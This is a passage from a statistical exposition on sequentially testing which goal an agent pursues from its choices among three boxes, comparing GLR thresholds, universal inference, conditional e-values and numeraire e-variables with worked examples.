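where T(x) approaches x in relative terms as x grows.

Their theorem compares the best-fitting parameter with the true one within a single family, so it doesn't directly cover a B-seeking hypothesis when the truth is an A-seeker. In the three-box example it does cover the random agent, which belongs to both goals. The behavior of any other A-seeker, with β above 0, can be produced by changing each of the random agent's B or C picks to an A with some fixed probability that depends on β. These changes never raise the GLR of H to G. The random agent is therefore the most likely of all A-seekers to be wrongly rejected, and a threshold that is safe for it is safe for all of them.

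At α = 5%, however, T is more than 12, so after twenty picks the threshold on the GLR exceeds ten million. It would fall below 2√n/α only after far more than a quadrillion picks. Kaufmann and Koolen acknowledge that their general threshold seems to be about 10 above the ideal on the logarithmic scale. They designed it for harder problems, in which a tester samples from several sources with separate unknown parameters and adds up the evidence. It remains valid however the tester chooses the next source.

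If the tester commits to a maximum of n picks, an older bound by Garivier and Cappé (2011), which Kaufmann and Koolen restate, is more useful. The logarithm of its threshold is the larger solution u of

u − log u = 1 + log log n + log(1/α)

For α = 5%, this older bound gives a threshold of about 1,150 for twenty picks, 4,200 for ten thousand and 6,600 for a million. The square-root threshold is 179, 4,000 and 40,000 for the same numbers of picks, so the older bound becomes better at around ten thousand picks.

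### Calibrating the threshold by simulation

General bounds are cautious because they cover many models. A tester who knows the menu and the maximum number of picks can instead simulate A-seekers, record the highest GLR each run reaches, and choose a threshold that at most 5% of runs reach. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of an estimated 5% rate is about 0.2 percentage points. In the three-box example, the tester can use an exact count instead of simulating.

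It is hard to choose which competence level to simulate. Suppose a tester expects an A-seeker to have β = 1 and allows at most twenty picks. A threshold of 9 keeps the false-rejection rate just under 5% for that agent. But two Bs in a row are enough to reach 9, and a random agent starts with two Bs 11% of the time, so the test rejects a random agent at least that often.

| Threshold | Chance of rejecting G for a random agent |
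| --- | --- |
| 9, calibrated at β = 1 | 15.5% |
| 20, the uncorrected 1/α | 5.7% |
| 28, calibrated at β = 0 | 3.1% |
| 2√n/α, which rises to 179 | 1.5% |

A threshold of 28 is therefore safe at every competence level for up to twenty picks, since the random agent is the worst case. It is less than a sixth of what the square-root rule requires at pick twenty. The false-rejection rate is 3.1% rather than closer to 5% because three opening Bs give a GLR of exactly 27. With a threshold of 27, those sequences would also lead to rejection, and the rate would be 5.3%.

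In *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates*, Bartroff and Song (2013) also define critical values so that they limit the error rate for every parameter value in the null hypothesis. Standard software or closed formulas can supply such critical values in many common problems, but for a less common model of an agent, the tester has to find the worst case among those parameter values.

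The random agent is not always the worst case. Suppose the null goal makes A worth 1, B worth 0.9 and C worth 0, and the alternative is H. An agent with the null goal is most likely to pick B when β is about 2.2, where the probability is 42%. If its first four choices are all B, the GLR reaches 32. This happens 3.1% of the time with β = 2.2 but only 1.2% of the time with random choice. Simulating only random agents would therefore underestimate how often the GLR gets this high when the null goal is true.

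The safe procedure is to simulate a fine grid of β values and use the highest threshold that any of them requires. Simulating only the β that best fits the observed record reintroduces the problem of plugging in an estimate, since an agent may look more competent than it is. Simulation also can't establish a fixed threshold for a test with no limit on the number of picks, because the guarantee covers only the maximum number of picks that the tester simulated.

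### What the optimality theorems promise

Sequential statistics has long used the GLR, mostly in problems where the tester eventually accepts one hypothesis. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. In 1962, Gideon Schwarz derived a GLR test for two hypotheses about a single parameter, with an indifference zone between them. The tester loses c for each observation and 1 for a wrong decision. The test compares the best-fitting parameter with the nearest edge of each hypothesis and stops when the log-likelihood ratio against one of them reaches log(1/c).

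As c approaches zero, Schwarz's test approximately minimizes the expected total cost. Gary Lorden (1977) lowered the threshold slightly and corrected for overshoot, so that the expected total cost exceeded the minimum by only a negligible fraction of the cost of one observation. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, also credits him with a test among several fully specified hypotheses that comes equally close to the minimum when observations are independent. That test would suit a tester with many candidate goals only if β were known.

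Lorden's open-ended GLR test from 1973 is the closest to the test in this section. It stops only to reject a simple null hypothesis, and it is first-order optimal under every alternative.

Lai (1988) replaced the constant boundary with one that depends on the number of observations, n. The required log evidence is roughly log(1/(cn)), so it falls as the test goes on. The square-root threshold rises. They differ because Lai was solving a different problem, in which every observation carries a penalty. If the test is still undecided after many observations, the parameter is probably close to the border, and the tester does better to stop and decide. One version of Lai's theory works without an indifference zone.

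Without that zone, a test that always ends in a decision can't keep both error rates low for every parameter value. The probability of each decision changes continuously with the parameter, so it is nearly the same just on either side of the border. If the test chooses the second hypothesis 30% of the time there, it is wrong about 30% of the time on the first hypothesis's side and about 70% of the time on the second's. Whatever the percentage, the two worst-case error rates add up to at least 100%. The same problem arises when both goals include the random agent. Lai's test can still minimize the average loss over a prior distribution, but it can't keep both error rates low at every competence level.

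Lai also proved that, with an indifference zone, the GLR test is first-order optimal among tests with the same error rates, uniformly over a range of parameter values. Lai and Zhang (1994) extended the method to models with several parameters, which would be useful for an agent whose competence can't be described by a single number.

Pan and colleagues analyze a related test, the generalized sequential probability ratio test. It computes the log-likelihood ratio of each distribution in the alternative family to a single null distribution, and stops when the largest of these ratios rises above one boundary or falls below another. They require the test to finish within n observations with probability at least 1 − ε, and study how quickly the two error rates can shrink as n grows. The best exponential rates do not depend on ε, so allowing the test to exceed n observations more often doesn't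 improve them.

For example, suppose the null hypothesis is the random agent and the alternative is B-seekers that pick B between 50% and 90% of the time. The smallest divergence between such a B-seeker and the random agent is 0.059, so the lowest achievable false rejection rate falls roughly as e^(−0.059n). This is 0.3% for n = 100 but 31% for n = 20, and the formula leaves out factors that matter when n is this small. For two simple hypotheses, Pan and colleagues report that a requirement of this kind reduces the achievable rate by an amount proportional to 1/√n, which approaches zero slowly as n grows.

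First-order theorems are also little help in judging whether a threshold is right at α = 5%. They compare error rates on a logarithmic scale, and the ratio of log α to log 10α approaches 1 as α approaches zero. Such a theorem can therefore treat tests with error rates of α and 10α as equivalent, although at α = 5% the second would reject half of all true goals. First-order optimality is a good reason to expect a GLR test to be fast, but the assurance that it rarely rejects a true goal has to come from an inequality that holds at every sample size, such as the one behind 2√n/α, or from a calibration that covers the worst competence level.

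## How does universal inference protect every competence level?

Dividing a mixture under H by the largest likelihood under G gave a valid test with the ordinary threshold of 20. That ratio is an example of universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019) proposed in *Universal Inference* for statistical models in which nobody knows how the usual likelihood ratio behaves. The method needs only a likelihood that the tester can compute and maximize, so it suits a goal hypothesis with unknown β.

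### The algorithm

To test G against H, the tester does the following at every pick:

1. Before the pick, forecast a probability for each box, using only earlier picks.
2. After the pick, take the probability that the forecast gave to the chosen box and multiply it into a running product.
3. Find the β ≥ 0 that makes the whole record so far most probable for an A-seeker.
4. Divide the running product by the record's probability under that β. Reject G if the result is at least 1/α.

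In one formula, the evidence against G after n picks is

(product of the forecast probabilities of the n picks) / (largest likelihood of the n picks under G, over all β ≥ 0)

The forecasts can come from a mixture over the B-seeker's competence or from a smoothed estimate of it. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule fits both descriptions. It sets the probability of B to the smoothed frequency of past Bs and splits the remaining probability equally between A and C.

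Suppose the twenty picks came in the order A B B C B B B A B B B B C B B B A B C B. Some of the steps look like this.

| Pick | Box | Forecast probability of that box | Best-fitting β under G | Evidence against G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 25% | infinite | 0.25 |
| 2 | B | 25% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | 50% | 0 | 0.84 |
| 4 | C | 19% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 12 | B | 71% | 0 | 17.5 |
| 13 | C | 13% | 0 | 7.1 |
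| 15 | B | 70% | 0 | 30.2 |
| 20 | B | 68% | 0 | 47.4 |

The test rejects G at pick 15. The first three rows show the refitting. After one pick of A, the best fit is a perfect A-seeker, which would have made that pick with probability 1. Two picks later the random agent fits best, so the probability of the first pick drops to a third. The denominator is always the probability of the entire record under the current β. Albrecht and Stone's observer did not re-evaluate earlier actions, so an early misjudgment of competence could permanently count against the true type.

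Refitting after every pick can be slow if each fit requires planning. Wasserman and colleagues suggest starting each search from the previous estimate and note that the tester can also update after groups of observations. With a fixed menu, refitting takes very little computation.

### Why it is valid

Suppose G is true and the agent's competence is β*. Then, after any number of picks,

evidence against G = forecast product / largest likelihood under G

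≤ forecast product / likelihood under G with β*

because β* is one of the values in the maximization. The second ratio is an ordinary likelihood ratio with the true distribution in its denominator, so by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The evidence against G is never larger, so it can't reach 1/α more often.

The same argument works for every β ≥ 0, which gives uniform error control.

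### Why hindsight is allowed only in the denominator

The tester fits the denominator after seeing the picks, which would not be valid for the numerator. For a single pick, the forecast gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The largest likelihoods under G are 1 for A and 1/3 for each of the others. Dividing the forecast by these likelihoods gives evidence of 0.25 after A, 1.5 after B and 0.75 after C. The evidence averages 0.83 for a random agent and is always 0.25 for a perfect A-seeker. Both averages are below 1, as the definition of an e-process requires.

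If the tester also fitted the B-seeker after the pick, as the GLR does, the evidence would be 0.33 after A, 3 after B and 1 after C, an average of 1.44 for a random agent. Because that average is above 1, a bet with these payoffs would make money on average even when G is true. Fitting the denominator after the pick can only favor the null hypothesis, so it can reduce the test's power but never make the test invalid.

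A tester can also introduce hindsight into the numerator by choosing the forecasting method after seeing the data. Take the null goal with a second-best option, under which A is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 and C is worth nothing. On the twenty picks, the Krichevsky–Trofimov forecasts give evidence of 14.6 against it. Dropping the part of the mixture where P(B) is below 1/3 raises the evidence to 24.0. Either number is valid if the tester chose the method beforehand, but it is not valid to try both and report the larger. Wasserman and colleagues warn about such cherry-picking and recommend averaging, which preserves the guarantee. The average here is 19.3, just below the threshold for rejection.

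For some null hypotheses, a test can accumulate evidence only by fitting in hindsight. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (Gangrade, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2023) considers the hypothesis that observations come from some normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. It proves that a gambler whose every bet must be fair or unfavorable under all these distributions can never gain anything. The e-process from universal inference can still grow, because each distribution has its own gambler and the e-process only has to stay at or below the wealth of the poorest one.

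### Both tests on the twenty picks

The evidence against G is about 47, with the random agent as the best fit, and it does not depend on the order of the picks. Wasserman and colleagues show that its reciprocal, here 2.1%, is a p-value that remains valid at any time.

To test H, the tester swaps the roles of A and B. The forecasts now come from a mixture of A-seekers, and the natural log of their product is −21.98. The best-fitting B-seeker picks B 70% of the time and has a log-likelihood of −16.38. The evidence against H is therefore e^(−5.61), or about 1/270. At the 5% level, the tester rejects G but not H.

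The tester can also use the first set of forecasts to estimate competence. For each B-seeker, the tester divides the forecast product by that agent's likelihood and keeps every β for which the ratio is below 20. After the twenty picks, the β values from 0.12 to 3.3 remain, which correspond to picking B between 36% and 93% of the time. No A-seeker remains. Because all these ratios share the same numerator, the chance that the tester ever excludes the agent's true combination of goal and β is at most 5%. Wasserman and colleagues call the series of sets that remain after each pick a confidence sequence.

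The alternative doesn't have to be H, or any goal at all. A tester who suspects only that G is wrong can forecast each box with probability

(number of times the agent picked that box + 1/2) / (number of picks so far + 3/2)

This allows for every possible split among the three boxes, so it has more to estimate. The evidence against G on the twenty picks is therefore 12.8 rather than 47, and the tester doesn't reject G. It helps when the agent has a goal the tester didn't think of. If the agent picks C five times in a row, the evidence is 22 against each of G and H, and the tester rejects both.

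### What the guarantee covers

The 5% limit holds for every β ≥ 0, every stopping rule, and every forecasting method that uses only past picks, however badly the method predicts.

The guarantee also holds when the tester chooses each menu in response to earlier choices. Wasserman and colleagues point out that the observations need not be independent, as long as the tester can calculate their conditional likelihoods. In a goal test, the tester multiplies the probabilities of the agent's choices, each given the menu offered, and maximizes the product over a single β for the entire record. The tester may use earlier choices to pick the next menu, but may not drop a menu from the record because of what the agent chose from it.

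Fitting one β across menus can yield evidence that no single menu provides. On boxes D and E, the H-agent from the earlier example is indistinguishable from a G-agent with β = 0.2, but on boxes A and B the closest G-agent has β = 0. No single β fits both menus. If the tester offers them equally often, a pair of picks, one from each menu, has a separation of 0.155, compared with 0.111 for the A-and-B pick alone. This extra evidence is valid only if the agent is equally competent on both menus, an assumption that needs separate examination.

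### When the choice model is wrong

The proof also assumes that the true distribution is in the null hypothesis. Suppose an agent has the goal under which A is worth 1, B 0.9 and C nothing, but it trembles instead of following the Boltzmann formula. It deliberately picks A 40% of the time and otherwise picks a box at random, so it picks A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. A Boltzmann agent with this goal would pick B and C equally often only if it picked all three boxes equally often. With the unrestricted forecasts, the evidence against the true goal grows by about 0.09 per pick in the long run, and the test rejects that goal after about 80 picks.

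With a narrower alternative, the evidence against the goal happens to shrink on average in this example, because the forecasts designed for H assume that A and C are equally likely, which describes this agent even worse than the Boltzmann formula does. An unrestricted alternative detects any error in the null hypothesis, so the tester can't tell from a rejection whether the goal or the model of mistakes was wrong.

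Putting both kinds of mistake into the null hypothesis fixes this. The denominator becomes the larger of the best Boltzmann likelihood and the best tremble likelihood, and the same proof applies. Wasserman and colleagues also discuss raising the likelihoods to a power between 0 and 1, which other statisticians have suggested for making inference more robust. This remains valid when the model is right, but it weakens all evidence. With a power of 1/2, the 47 against G falls to 6.9. A bad model can still cause a wrong rejection, but more slowly.

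### When the optimizer misses the maximum

A numerical search that stops short of the best β makes the denominator too small and the evidence too large, and this error can grow without limit. Suppose the agent is a perfect A-seeker but the software only tries values of β up to 3. An A-seeker with β = 3 picks A only 91% of the time, while the unrestricted forecasts soon give A a probability close to 1. After 86 picks of A in a row, the evidence against G, the hypothesis that the agent wants A, reaches 20, and the test rejects G. With the correct maximum, at infinite β, the evidence would be 1/173.

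Local peaks in the likelihood cause the same problem. In the earlier planning example, where an agent chose between a sure reward and a second decision, the likelihood had a low peak at β = 0 and a higher one near β = 2.1. If the agent goes on to the second decision in 11 of 20 trials, a search that stops at β = 0 inflates the evidence by only 10%. At the same rate, the evidence is 2.7 times too large after 200 trials and about 22,000 times too large after 2,000.

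The search for the maximum likelihood doesn't have to be exact, because Wasserman and colleagues show that any upper bound on the maximum can replace it. With a fixed menu, such a bound is easy to get because the log-likelihood is concave in β and so never rises above its tangent lines. In the test of H on the twenty picks, if the tester tries only β = 1 and β = 2, the true maximum is 1.5 times the better of the two likelihoods. The tangents to the log-likelihood at those two points cross at a height that corresponds to a likelihood 1.7 times the true maximum. Using that likelihood as the denominator weakens the evidence somewhat but keeps the test valid.

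Some optimizers have a guaranteed limit on how far their result can be from the maximum. Gangrade and colleagues use this limit to correct the evidence directly. If the log-likelihood is certain to be within 1 of its maximum, the tester divides the evidence by e. The evidence of 47 against G would then fall to about 17, which is not enough to reject G.

It is harder when the tester can run a model of the agent but can't calculate its choice probabilities, as with some complicated planners. One might train a neural network to estimate the likelihood ratios and plug them in, but Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, explain that this generally destroys the guarantee. Their own method simulates K fresh observations from each candidate model. It scores the real observation and the simulated ones with the same function, then multiplies the evidence against that candidate by

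score of the real observation / average score of all K + 1 observations

If the candidate is correct, the real observation is one more draw from the same distribution, so this factor averages exactly 1 however bad the scoring function is. The factor can't exceed K + 1, so using few simulations limits how much evidence one pick can provide. To reject a goal, the tester needs enough evidence against every β. Cortinovis and colleagues acknowledge that running the method on a grid of parameter values gives no guarantee for values between the grid points.

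### What refitting and learning cost

No valid test can have a higher growth rate than the likelihood ratio of the agent's true distribution to the closest null distribution. Universal inference falls short of this ratio because the tester must learn the alternative from the data and because the test refits the null distribution to each record.

Hao and Grünwald (2024), in *E-Values for exponential families*, calculated both losses for a class of models that includes Boltzmann choice from a fixed menu. When the tester knows the alternative, the only loss comes from refitting. In long records with one unknown parameter, its average on the logarithmic scale is

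1/2 × (variance of the value per pick under the true distribution) / (variance under the closest null distribution)

and it doesn't grow with the number of picks. With d unknown parameters of the null, the loss is about d/2 if the variances are similar. An agent with separate parameters for choosing a target and hitting it would therefore cost the tester about twice as much as one with β alone, provided that its model belongs to the same class.

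Learning the alternative causes a larger loss, equal to (d/2) log n plus a bounded amount when there are d unknown parameters. The approximate averages below are for an agent that picks B 70% of the time and A and C 15% each, tested against the null goal with a second-best option.

| Picks | Log evidence with both distributions known | Lost by refitting the null | Lost by learning the alternative |
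| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 22 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 221 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

So protection against every β costs a factor of 1.5 in the evidence, about two picks' worth. Not knowing how good a B-seeker the agent might be costs three times as much after twenty picks and eight times as much after a thousand. (The second column already includes the cost of facing the closest null agent, which no test avoids.)

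Refitting β loses almost no evidence against G in a long record, because the best-fitting β nearly always stays at its lower limit of 0. For a B-seeker that picks B 60% of the time, the test needs about 30 picks on average. The theoretical minimum is about 20, and the GLR with its corrected threshold needs roughly 35.

Hao and Grünwald also compare universal inference with other e-values. If the alternative is known, a better e-value exists, but its advantage doesn't grow with the number of observations, n. When the tester has to learn the alternative, the e-value that clearly performs best conditions on a summary of the data that makes the nuisance parameters drop out. With d parameters, its logarithm exceeds that of universal inference by (d/2) log n, so with one parameter and a hundred observations the e-value is about ten times as large.

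That comparison doesn't settle which method to use for goal tests. The winner usually isn't an e-process, so it is valid at one planned sample size but not under optional stopping. The comparison also requires one summary of the data to suit both hypotheses, but the likelihood under G depends on the number of As and the likelihood under H on the number of Bs. A third method, which finds the best null distribution separately for each observation, does give an e-process. In Hao and Grünwald's normal models, it beats universal inference when the alternative has less spread than the null, but when the alternative has more spread, its evidence always stays at 1.

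### How conservative it is

A test is conservative if its real false-rejection rate is well below the permitted one. Statisticians know most about how conservative universal inference is for a fixed sample, where the tester fits the alternative on one half of the data and computes the likelihood ratio on the other. With the twenty picks in the order above, the tester fits a B-seeker that picks B 70% of the time to the first ten, and the last ten give a ratio of 16 against G. The sequential test reached 47 because it uses every pick twice, first to test a prediction and then to update the fit.

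Ramdas and Wang report that, in well-behaved models, the split version's confidence sets are less than twice as wide as the standard ones. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many observations. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) likewise reports a typical efficiency loss of a factor of 2 to 4 when there are no nuisance parameters.

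Takatsu (2025), in *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference*, worked out the real error rate of the split version in large samples. A confidence set with a nominal level of 95% contains the true parameter at least 99.28% of the time, so the real error rate is at most 0.72%. The number has a simple origin. In large samples the log-likelihood ratio at the true parameter is roughly normal, with some variance s² and a mean of −s²/2. The chance that it exceeds log(1/α) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

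log(1/α)/s + s/2

The minimum of this expression is √(2 log(1/α)), or 2.45 at α = 5%. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.45 only 0.72% of the time. The actual s depends on the error of the initial estimate. If that estimate converges faster or slower than the usual square-root rate, the false-rejection rate goes to zero. Takatsu expects this to be common when there are many parameters. When the model is wrong, the confidence set can be too wide, exactly right or invalid.

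This limit doesn't apply to the sequential test, which has many chances to cross the threshold. In the three-box example, a count of all sequences gives the test of G with Krichevsky–Trofimov forecasts about a 2% chance of falsely rejecting a random agent within twenty picks. That is less than half the permitted rate, but the permitted rate also covers false rejections after the twentieth pick.

Takatsu's correction brings the split version's error rate to exactly 5% in large samples, but it gives up the guarantee at finite sample sizes. A tester who wants to keep that guarantee can randomize the threshold, as *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* suggests. If the test stops without a rejection, the tester draws one random number between 0 and 20 and rejects if the evidence exceeds it. With the evidence of 12.8 from the unrestricted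 forecasts, the tester would reject with probability 64%. But two testers with identical records can reach different conclusions.

This conservativeness may be acceptable, depending on the alternatives. Wasserman and colleagues tested whether 200 observations came from one normal distribution or a mixture of two, a problem for which the classical likelihood ratio test is unreliable. Universal inference almost never wrongly rejected the single distribution, although the permitted rate was 10%, and it had reasonable power once the centers of the two distributions were more than two standard deviations apart. A simulation-based bootstrap test detected mixtures more often and kept its error rate below 10% in this experiment, but nobody has proved that it always does.

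### When a false goal is eventually rejected

A valid test may still never reject a false goal. Gangrade and colleagues separate the evidence into two parts that show when it will:

log evidence = (how much worse the best null agent fits than the true distribution) − (how much worse the forecasts were than the true distribution)

On the twenty picks, if the true B-seeker picks B 70% of the time, the first part is 5.60 and the second part, the forecaster's regret, is 1.74. The difference is 3.86, the logarithm of 47. If the picks are independent, the first part eventually grows in proportion to the separation between the agent and the null goal. If the regret per pick ends up below that separation, the evidence grows exponentially and the test is certain to reject. Krichevsky–Trofimov regret grows only like (1/2) log n, so the test eventually rejects G for every B-seeker with β above 0.

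Gangrade and colleagues prove a similar result for a much larger null hypothesis, the family of log-concave densities. These distributions are single-peaked and include the normal. The test is certain to reject if the regret per observation stays below about 1/25 of a squared distance between the true distribution and the closest log-concave one. They consider the factor of 1/25 pessimistic.

The condition fails when the menus offered don't separate the two goals, and it can fail when the forecasts are too narrow. Suppose the agent always picks C, and the tester's forecasts come only from B-seekers with β ≥ 0. Of these, the random agent predicts C best, but it also belongs to G, so the evidence against G never exceeds 1 even though G is false. With the unrestricted forecasts, five picks were enough.

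The forecasts can be wrong, however, as long as they beat the best null agent by a steady margin. The full Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture for B, used on the same agent, never detects that the agent wants C, because it always treats A and C alike. It does detect that the agent avoids B, which no A-seeker does without picking A more often, and the test rejects G after twelve picks.

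## Can the competence parameter be eliminated from the test?

Universal inference refits β after every pick because the null hypothesis contains every competence level. A tester can sometimes avoid this by betting only on features of the record that have the same distribution at every β. In other cases, a single competence level or a fixed mixture of levels can represent all the others. A tester with outside information about β can also exclude some levels, with a small extra risk of error.

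### Betting only on picks that are not A

An agent that seeks A has no reason to prefer B to C. Under G, it picks each with probability 1/(e^β + 2). A pick other than A is therefore B half the time, whatever β is. The tester can ignore picks of A and treat the rest as tosses of a coin that is fair under G.

Before each pick, the tester forecasts a probability f that the agent will choose B if it doesn't choose A. The pick then multiplies the evidence against G by

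- 1 if it is A
- 2f if it is B
- 2(1 − f) if it is C

Under G the average factor is

P(A) × 1 + (1 − P(A)) × (½ × 2f + ½ × 2(1 − f)) = 1

at every β. As Chugg and colleagues explain, a running product of e-values is an e-process if each of them is valid given the past. The ordinary threshold of 20 therefore gives uniform error control, and β appears nowhere in the calculation. This is a conditional e-value, because it uses only the probabilities of B and C given that the pick is one of the two.

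After the tester drops the As from the earlier twenty picks, 14 Bs and 3 Cs remain. With Krichevsky–Trofimov forecasts, the evidence against G is 9.0.

| Method | Competence allowed under G | Evidence against G | Evidence if forecasts come only from B-seekers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioning | any β, including negative | 9.0 | 18 |
| Universal inference | any β, including negative | 8.4 | 14 |
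| Universal inference | β ≥ 0 | 47 | 78 |

The last column is higher because the full Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture gives weight to agents unlike any B-seeker, such as those that prefer C to B. With the picks in the order used earlier, the conditional evidence in that column reaches 21.7 at pick 16. A sequential tester would have rejected G at that point, although the evidence falls back to 18 by pick 20.

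The difference between 8.4 and 47 comes from the A choices. An A-seeker with β ≥ 0 picks A at least a third of the time, so three As in twenty choices count against G. If β can be negative, an "A-seeker" with β = −1.04 fits the low count exactly. Excluding negative values therefore makes the evidence 5.7 times stronger. The conditional test can't benefit from this because it discards the As. It would never reject G for an agent that alternates between B and C and never picks A.

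If β can be negative, discarding the As doesn't slow the test in the long run. For a B-seeker that picks B 60% of the time, the conditional evidence can grow by at most 0.105 per pick on average, which equals the separation from G when β can be any real number. The two are equal because the closest version of G picks A as often as the agent does, so it differs from the agent only in how it divides the remaining picks. With β ≥ 0 the separation is 0.148, so a tester who is sure that β isn't negative needs about 30% fewer picks with a test that uses the As.

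The conditional test also doesn't need the Boltzmann formula. It is valid for any agent that divides its non-A picks evenly and at random, such as a trembling A-seeker. But an agent that is indifferent between B and C might habitually take whichever is listed first. If B is always listed before C, this habit will look like a preference for B. The tester can prevent this by randomizing the order of B and C before each pick. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on which of the two is B, the randomization guarantees an even split.

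A simpler design offers only B and C. An A-seeker then chooses evenly at every β, and no pick is wasted. For the B-seeker above, the growth rate rises from 0.105 to 0.131. The tester can test H in the same way by offering A and C.

Rejecting G on this menu shows that the agent prefers B to C or C to B. That rules out the goal "only A has value", but the test would also reject G for an agent that likes A best and B second. A tester who wants to know whether A is the agent's favorite still has to offer A.

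### Conditioning on the total value

The same idea works for other goals. Under the Boltzmann model with a fixed menu, the probability of a record depends on the agent's choices only through their total value. All sequences with the same total are therefore equally probable at every β. If the tester conditions on the total, β disappears, and the evidence is

(probability of the record under the alternative, given the total) × (number of sequences with that total)

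Hao and Grünwald prove that this is a valid e-value. Under the null, its average among records with the same total is 1, so its overall average is also 1.

Conditioning is useful only if sequences that the two goals treat differently have the same total. This is common under G, where about 149 million sequences of twenty picks contain exactly three As. It is rarer when a second-best option also has value. Suppose the null goal makes A worth 1, B worth 0.9 and C worth nothing. The twenty picks are then worth 15.6 in total, and only one other set of counts gives that total: 12 As, 4 Bs and 4 Cs. The observed counts can be ordered in 775,200 ways and the other set in 8,817,900. Given the total, an agent with the null goal would produce the observed counts only 8.1% of the time, while a B-seeker that picks B 70% of the time would almost always produce them. The evidence is therefore 12.4, not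 far below the 14.6 from universal inference.

But that depends on the exact value of B. If B is worth 0.91 instead of 0.9, no two sets of counts have the same total until the hundredth pick. The total then determines how often the agent picked each box, and only the order remains random. When picks are independent, all orders are equally likely under either goal, so the evidence is exactly 1 whatever the agent does. A change of 0.01 in the assumed value of B therefore makes the test useless for the first 99 picks, although it hardly changes how the agent would behave.

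Conditioning on the total can also fail under optional stopping. With B worth 0.9, ten Bs in a row give evidence of 11. An eleventh pick changes this to 111 if it is B, 2 if it is A and 6 if it is C. If the agent picks at random, one more pick therefore raises the evidence from 11 to about 40 on average, even though the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a tester stops after ten picks, but takes an eleventh if all ten are B. For an agent with the null goal and β = 2.2, the expected evidence is then 1.006, slightly above the limit of 1 for an e-process.

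Betting only on the non-A picks avoids the problem because the tester can settle each bet immediately. If the tester instead conditions on the total of twenty picks, they compare the record with other twenty-pick records, and that comparison group changes after the next pick.

### The hardest competence level to reject

The tester can also replace the whole null hypothesis with its hardest member. In the three-box example, that is the random agent.

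Suppose an A-seeker picks A with probability a, and the forecast is a B-seeker that picks B with probability h. The ratio of the B-seeker to the random agent is 3h after a pick of B and 3(1 − h)/2 after a pick of A or C. If the agent is the A-seeker, the ratio averages

a × 3(1 − h)/2 + (1 − a)/2 × 3h + (1 − a)/2 × 3(1 − h)/2

which simplifies to

1 − ¾ × (3h − 1) × (a − 1/3)

An A-seeker with β ≥ 0 has a ≥ 1/3, and a B-seeker with β ≥ 0 has h ≥ 1/3, so neither bracket is negative. The average is therefore at most 1 for every A-seeker, and it equals 1 for the random agent. Because this holds at every pick, the running product is an e-process even if the tester revises h as the picks come in, provided h never drops below 1/3. If β could be negative, a could be less than 1/3, and the average would then exceed 1 for any h above 1/3.

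For a known B-seeker, no e-value for G does better on average than R, the B-seeker's probability of the data divided by the random agent's. Let X be any e-value for G. When the data come from the B-seeker, the average of X/R equals the average of X for a random agent, because dividing by R turns the B-seeker's probabilities into the random agent's. The random agent belongs to G, so that average is at most 1.

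Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2025), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, prove that an e-value with this property exists for every null hypothesis and every fully specified alternative, with no conditions on either. They call it the numeraire, after the finance term for the investment against which all others are measured. It also has the largest expected logarithm under the alternative. In most problems, the numeraire is the ratio of the alternative to its reverse information projection onto the null, which is the mixture of null distributions with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the alternative.

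The projection may be a single distribution, like the random agent here. Larsson and colleagues show that it always is for a one-parameter exponential family, such as Boltzmann choice from a fixed menu, if the alternative belongs to the same family and lies beyond the edge of the null. Their result would cover a test of whether an A-seeker meets a competence floor, where the closest null agent is the one exactly at the floor. It doesn't cover G against H, because B-seekers aren't in the A-seeking family, so the tester needs the calculation above for that case.

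### Why universal inference can be improved

Universal inference divides by the largest likelihood under the null. The numeraire divides by the likelihood under the projection, which is a mixture of null distributions or a limit of such mixtures, and an average of likelihoods cannot exceed the largest of them. For a known alternative, the numeraire is therefore never smaller than the universal-inference e-value, and for a composite null it is usually larger on some records. Larsson and colleagues have proved that universal inference is inadmissible, meaning that another valid method is never worse and sometimes better.

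The improvement is small for G. After a first pick of A, universal inference fits a perfect A-seeker, so its evidence is a third of the ratio to the random agent. Once A makes up no more than a third of the picks so far, the random agent is the best fit and the two methods give the same value. If the forecasts come only from B-seekers, both give 78 on the twenty picks.

The methods differ more when the best-fitting β keeps changing. Suppose B is worth 0.9 under the null goal, and the alternative picks B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each. The null agent closest to this alternative has β = 0.59. The likelihood ratio of the alternative to that agent averages at most 1 at every β, so it is a valid e-process without refitting. On the twenty picks, it gives evidence of 60. Universal inference with the same alternative uses β = 0.86, the value that best fits the record, and gives 54.

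To get the 60, the tester must specify the alternative in advance, though a bad choice reduces power but not validity. The tester can choose it by the worst case. *Optimal e-variables under constraints* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) describes a least favorable pair, one distribution from the null and one from the alternative, that together make testing as hard as possible. When such a pair exists, its likelihood ratio maximizes the lowest growth rate over all the alternatives.

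In the three-box example, suppose the tester wants to detect B-seekers that pick B at least 60% of the time. The least favorable pair is the random agent and the B-seeker that picks B exactly 60% of the time. Each B multiplies the evidence by 1.8, and each A or C multiplies it by 0.6. The growth rate is at least 0.148 for every agent in the target group. The twenty picks give evidence of 175, more than the tester got by learning the alternative, because the tester doesn't have to use any picks to estimate it. But for an agent that picks B 90% of the time, the fixed bet has a growth rate of only 0.48 per pick, compared with 0.70 for a bet designed for that agent. Without a competence floor under H, the worst case is a B-seeker that is almost random, and the guaranteed growth rate is zero.

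### When the closest rival is a mixture

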